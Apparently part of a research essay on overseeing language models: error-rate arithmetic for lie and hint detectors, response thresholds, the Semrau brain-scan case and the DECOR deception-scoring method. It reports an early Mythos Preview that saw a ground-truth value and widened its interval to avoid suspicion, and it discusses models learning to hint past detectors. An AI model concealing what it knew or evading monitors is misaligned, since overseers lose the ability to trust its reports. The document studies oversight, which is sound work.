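After Cooney and colleagues corrected its threshold, the Apollo probe detected 73.2% of the lies in a set of role-playing scenarios, with a 1% false positive rate. If an overseer ran a hint detector with the same rates on 10,000 messages, 100 of which contained a hint, it would flag about 73 of the hints and 99 of the 9,900 innocent messages. A flagged message would have only a 42.5% chance of containing a hint. If only 10 messages contained hints, the chance would fall to 6.8%.

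The odds that a flagged message is a hint are the odds before the reading multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of hints that the detector flags divided by the share of innocent messages that it flags. Here the ratio is 0.732/0.01, or 73.2. If 1% of messages are hints, the odds before the reading are 1 to 99. To be 95% sure that a flagged message is a hint, the overseer needs odds of 19 to 1, so the ratio would have to be 19 × 99, or 1,881.

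A detector that still caught 73.2% of hints could reach this ratio only if it flagged no more than about one innocent message in 2,570. To show that it was this accurate, she would need to test it on about 7,700 innocent messages that could pass for hints, without a single false alarm. This follows from the usual rule of thumb that if a detector raises no false alarms in n trials, its true false-alarm rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence.

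These figures assume the detector is screening messages that nobody yet suspects. If other evidence had already made the overseer 50% sure, the same reading would make her 98.7% sure. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the message, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 5,358, which would raise her confidence from 1% to 98%. Like the one about Bassa's remark, both calculations assume independent mistakes. Two probes that both react to any mention of corruption would share that mistake, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

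The rates also come from lies that models told on instruction, and nobody has measured them for insinuation. At a 1% false positive rate, the same probe detected only about one in twenty lies from models trained to lie. If it performed the same on hints, and 1% of all messages were hints, a flagged message would have less than a 5% chance of being one.

In the driver's game with half the officers honest, hinting stopped being worthwhile when r, an honest officer's chance of proving an offer she would otherwise have let pass, reached about 3%. A detector that caught 73.2% of offers would bring r to that level if she inspected one driver in 24 and courts always accepted the result. But if 1% of the drivers she inspected were making offers, courts that accepted every flag as proof would convict 99 innocent drivers for every 73 guilty ones. If courts required 95% certainty and had no other evidence,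 r would be zero. A detector can therefore deter hints before it can prove them, but only if someone is willing to punish innocent people too.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Cooney and colleagues distinguish the weak hope that lie detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools from the strong hope that the detectors will support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

One reason to settle for the weak hope is that overseers ultimately want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. Even a perfect lie detector would also miss a harmful goal if the model weren't aware enough of it to report it. But the strong hope may be worth pursuing because the most dangerous plans may need a model that knows its goal and keeps to it across many conversations. A single harmful act might be a mistake that won't happen again, while evidence of a goal behind it would suggest that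 the model will try again.

An overseer who wants to reject a denial outright needs something like the strong hope, but she can respond in many ways without rejecting it. Suppose a response does harm C if the model is innocent and prevents harm B if it is guilty. If the probability of guilt is p, the response is worthwhile when pB > (1−p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(B+C). This threshold is low for an investigation that takes a little time and high for a public accusation that could ruin a company's reputation.

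Courts and police also require stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. In the United States, an officer needs only reasonable suspicion to stop somebody briefly, a civil claimant usually must show that a claim is more likely true than not, and a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The thresholds in the table are illustrative, and the right-hand columns give the likelihood ratio a reading would need to reach each threshold by itself.

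| Response | Illustrative threshold | Ratio needed if 1% of messages are hints | Ratio needed if 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate further | 5% | 5 | 53 |
| Have a person approve each message | 20% | 25 | 250 |
| Retrain the model | 50% | 99 | 999 |
| Accuse it publicly | 95% | 1,881 | 18,981 |

A ratio of 73.2 justifies an investigation in both columns and human approval only in the first. It doesn't justify retraining or an accusation in either column. Even reaching the threshold may not be enough for an accusation, since a person can be 95% sure of something without knowing it. The overseer would also need evidence about the particular message, such as an experiment showing that the suspect state produced the words.

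### Clean readings and false alarms

If the detector finds nothing, the overseer still can't rule out a hint. A detector that catches 73.2% of hints misses 26.8% of them, and it also finds nothing in 99% of innocent messages. A negative result therefore multiplies the odds of a hint by 26.8/99, or about 0.27. If she was 50% sure beforehand that the message contained a hint, she should still be 21% sure. If she was 99% sure, as most people were about the driver's veiled bribe, she should still be 96% sure.

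In the strong hope's standard example, an overseer claims to be at least 95% sure that a model is innocent, meaning that it does not believe it has a certain goal. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was guilty, she would need a detector that caught about 95% of guilty models to make this claim. If she started at 1%, she would already be 99% sure of its innocence, and a clean reading would add little.

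The miss rate includes only failures that a trial can reveal. A detector may also measure the wrong thing, as a lie detector would if a model believed its own innocent account. If companies could present clean readings as proof of innocence, a model that had learned to hint without triggering the detector would be better protected than if nobody had inspected it.

A false alarm can harm an innocent speaker. The driver who really wanted to pay his fine at the roadside could face an arrest that costs him $1,000 instead of a $100 ticket, and other innocent drivers might stop asking. People disagree about whether a false accusation can wrong a model, but the model's users could lose a useful service, and the competitor would be suspected of having received an illegal proposal. Investigating the 99 false alarms in 10,000 messages would also take about 50 hours, at half an hour each.

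An overseer who retrained the model because of false alarms could teach it to avoid harmless remarks. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector's readings unreliable. Anthropic states that it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, although it sometimes corrected training problems it had found by monitoring features.

### One case against the six conditions

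An early version of Mythos Preview accidentally saw the number it was supposed to estimate, submitted it, and gave a wider confidence interval than it needed. Suppose it had then claimed that the interval reflected its honest uncertainty. The table shows how far Anthropic's evidence would support rejecting that claim.

| What the overseer must establish | What Anthropic reports | Established? |
|---|---|---|
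| The reading measures what its label claims | Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer's descriptions agreed with them | Partly, since Anthropic reports no test of these labels on similar innocent work |
| The state is the model's own aim | The episode came from internal use of the model, and nothing suggests that it was playing a part | Probably |
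| The state helped cause the interval | The model wrote about how the interval should look | Not by the reading, since Anthropic reports no intervention |
| The content matches | The verbalizer produced "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth" | Yes, if the verbalizer did not infer this from the model's written reasoning |
| Error rates are known | For monitoring during training, Anthropic flagged features that were stronger than in 99% of a reference set | No, since nobody knows what share of cover-ups this catches |
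| An outsider can repeat it | Anthropic used its own tools on an early version of a restricted model | No |

The overseer could use the model's written reasoning to refute its claim of honest uncertainty, without reading its internal states. If the model had written no reasoning, the overseer would have a well-matched description and some active features, but no experiment and no error rate. That would be a good reason to check the model's other estimates, but not enough to announce that it had deceived anybody.

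### What a court said about brain scans

The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit in the United States considered similar problems in *United States v. Semrau* (2012). Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of health care fraud, wanted to show the jury brain scans as evidence that he was telling the truth when he denied intending to cheat. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. The trial court excluded them, and the appeals court upheld the decision.

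One ground was that nobody knew the technique's error rate outside the laboratory. In the studies behind it, volunteers mostly lied because researchers told them to, with little at stake. Semrau was older than the volunteers, faced prison, and was answering questions about things he had done years earlier. Scientists also did not generally accept the method for use in real cases. Lie detectors for language models have a similar weakness, since many of their best results come from models that were instructed to lie.

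The courts also held that the scans could unfairly influence the jury. Semrau's side had arranged them without telling the prosecutors, who therefore couldn't contribute questions. The expert who ran the test admitted that he could not say whether any particular answer was true, only whether Semrau had been truthful overall. When one scan indicated deception, the expert blamed tiredness and scanned him again. An overseer would face the same objections if she chose the tool and the transcripts by herself, reported only the runs that suited her, or had a reading that showed general dishonesty but not what a particular remark meant.

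She could answer some of these objections better than Semrau's expert could. If the company had saved the transcript and the model, the other side could rerun the message and apply its own tests. It could also weaken the suspect state and see what the model wrote instead, which nobody could do to Semrau. These tests would not give an error rate for real hints. The decision also concerned one technique at one time, so it does not determine how a court would treat readings of a model.

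### Judging the words instead of the intention

Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, propose assessing deception without establishing intent. They argue that even a successful detector of intent would show that a model meant to deceive, but not how it did so. Their method compares what a model was told with what it wrote. It draws on Information Manipulation Theory, from communication studies, according to which people usually mislead others by manipulating true information rather than inventing facts.

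A language model first splits the information available to the speaker into single facts and gives each a weight from 1 to 3, according to how much it matters to the task. It then scores the reply from 0 to 1 on how far it manipulates each fact in four respects. These are quantity (leaving the fact out), quality (falsifying it), relation (changing the subject) and manner (being vague about it). If mᵢ is the average of the four scores for fact i and wᵢ is its weight, the overall score is:

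M = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The used-car model replied that the previous owner had never mentioned an accident. Suppose the accident has weight 3, the owner's silence has weight 2, and the fact that the model works for a dealer has weight 1. If the reply scores 1 on quantity, 0 on quality and 0.66 on both relation and manner for the accident, the average is 0.58. If it scores 0 for the other facts, M is 3 × 0.58/6, or 0.29. These scores are only an illustration, but they show how a reply with no false statement can get a substantial score. An outright lie about the accident that scored 1 on quantity and quality and 0 on everything else would get less, 0.25.

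Cai and colleagues tested the method on 600 replies that human annotators had labelled as deceptive or honest. It reached an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.899 for asking the same language model whether the reply was deceptive. On 47 longer conversations from another benchmark, it reached only 0.654, though asking the model did worse than chance, at 0.399. The weaker result on longer conversations matters for hints because a speaker can become more direct gradually, like the driver who begins with the weather.

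The method has advantages for an overseer. It needs no access to the model's internal states, so outsiders can repeat it, and it identifies which fact the reply mishandled. Sincerely believing an innocent account does not protect a speaker. The method also suits rules that forbid misleading a reasonable customer.

Cai and colleagues also describe two mistakes the method made. In one, it flagged an honest reply because it took a phrase about focusing on "personal well-being" to imply an illness. This is the police officer's problem again, since the auditor inferred a message that the speaker may not have intended. In the other, a salesperson admitted that a product was not designed for sensitive skin but still steered a customer who had it towards the product. The method scored the reply 0 on every fact. The admission made the reply look open, and the steering was in the advice, not in any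 omitted or obscured fact.

The human labels also reintroduce intention. The annotators agreed least about replies in education, partly because it was hard to tell strategic vagueness from a teacher's simplification, and the two differ mainly in purpose. An overseer who ignores purpose has to treat them the same way, so she will sometimes penalise a speaker who was only trying to be clear.

A veiled bribe would be harder still for this method. A driver who asks whether there is some way to settle the ticket here has not hidden or distorted any fact the officer needs. He is vague, but polite people are often vague too. An overseer would need a different standard, such as whether a reasonable officer would take the question as an offer, and the possibility of an innocent reading would then count in the driver's favour again.

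Where the method does apply, the overseer can act without proving what the car model intended. She can make it correct its reply, or have a person check its later ones, because the customer would have been misled whatever the intent. But she has not shown that the model's denial is false, so she has no grounds for saying that it lied.
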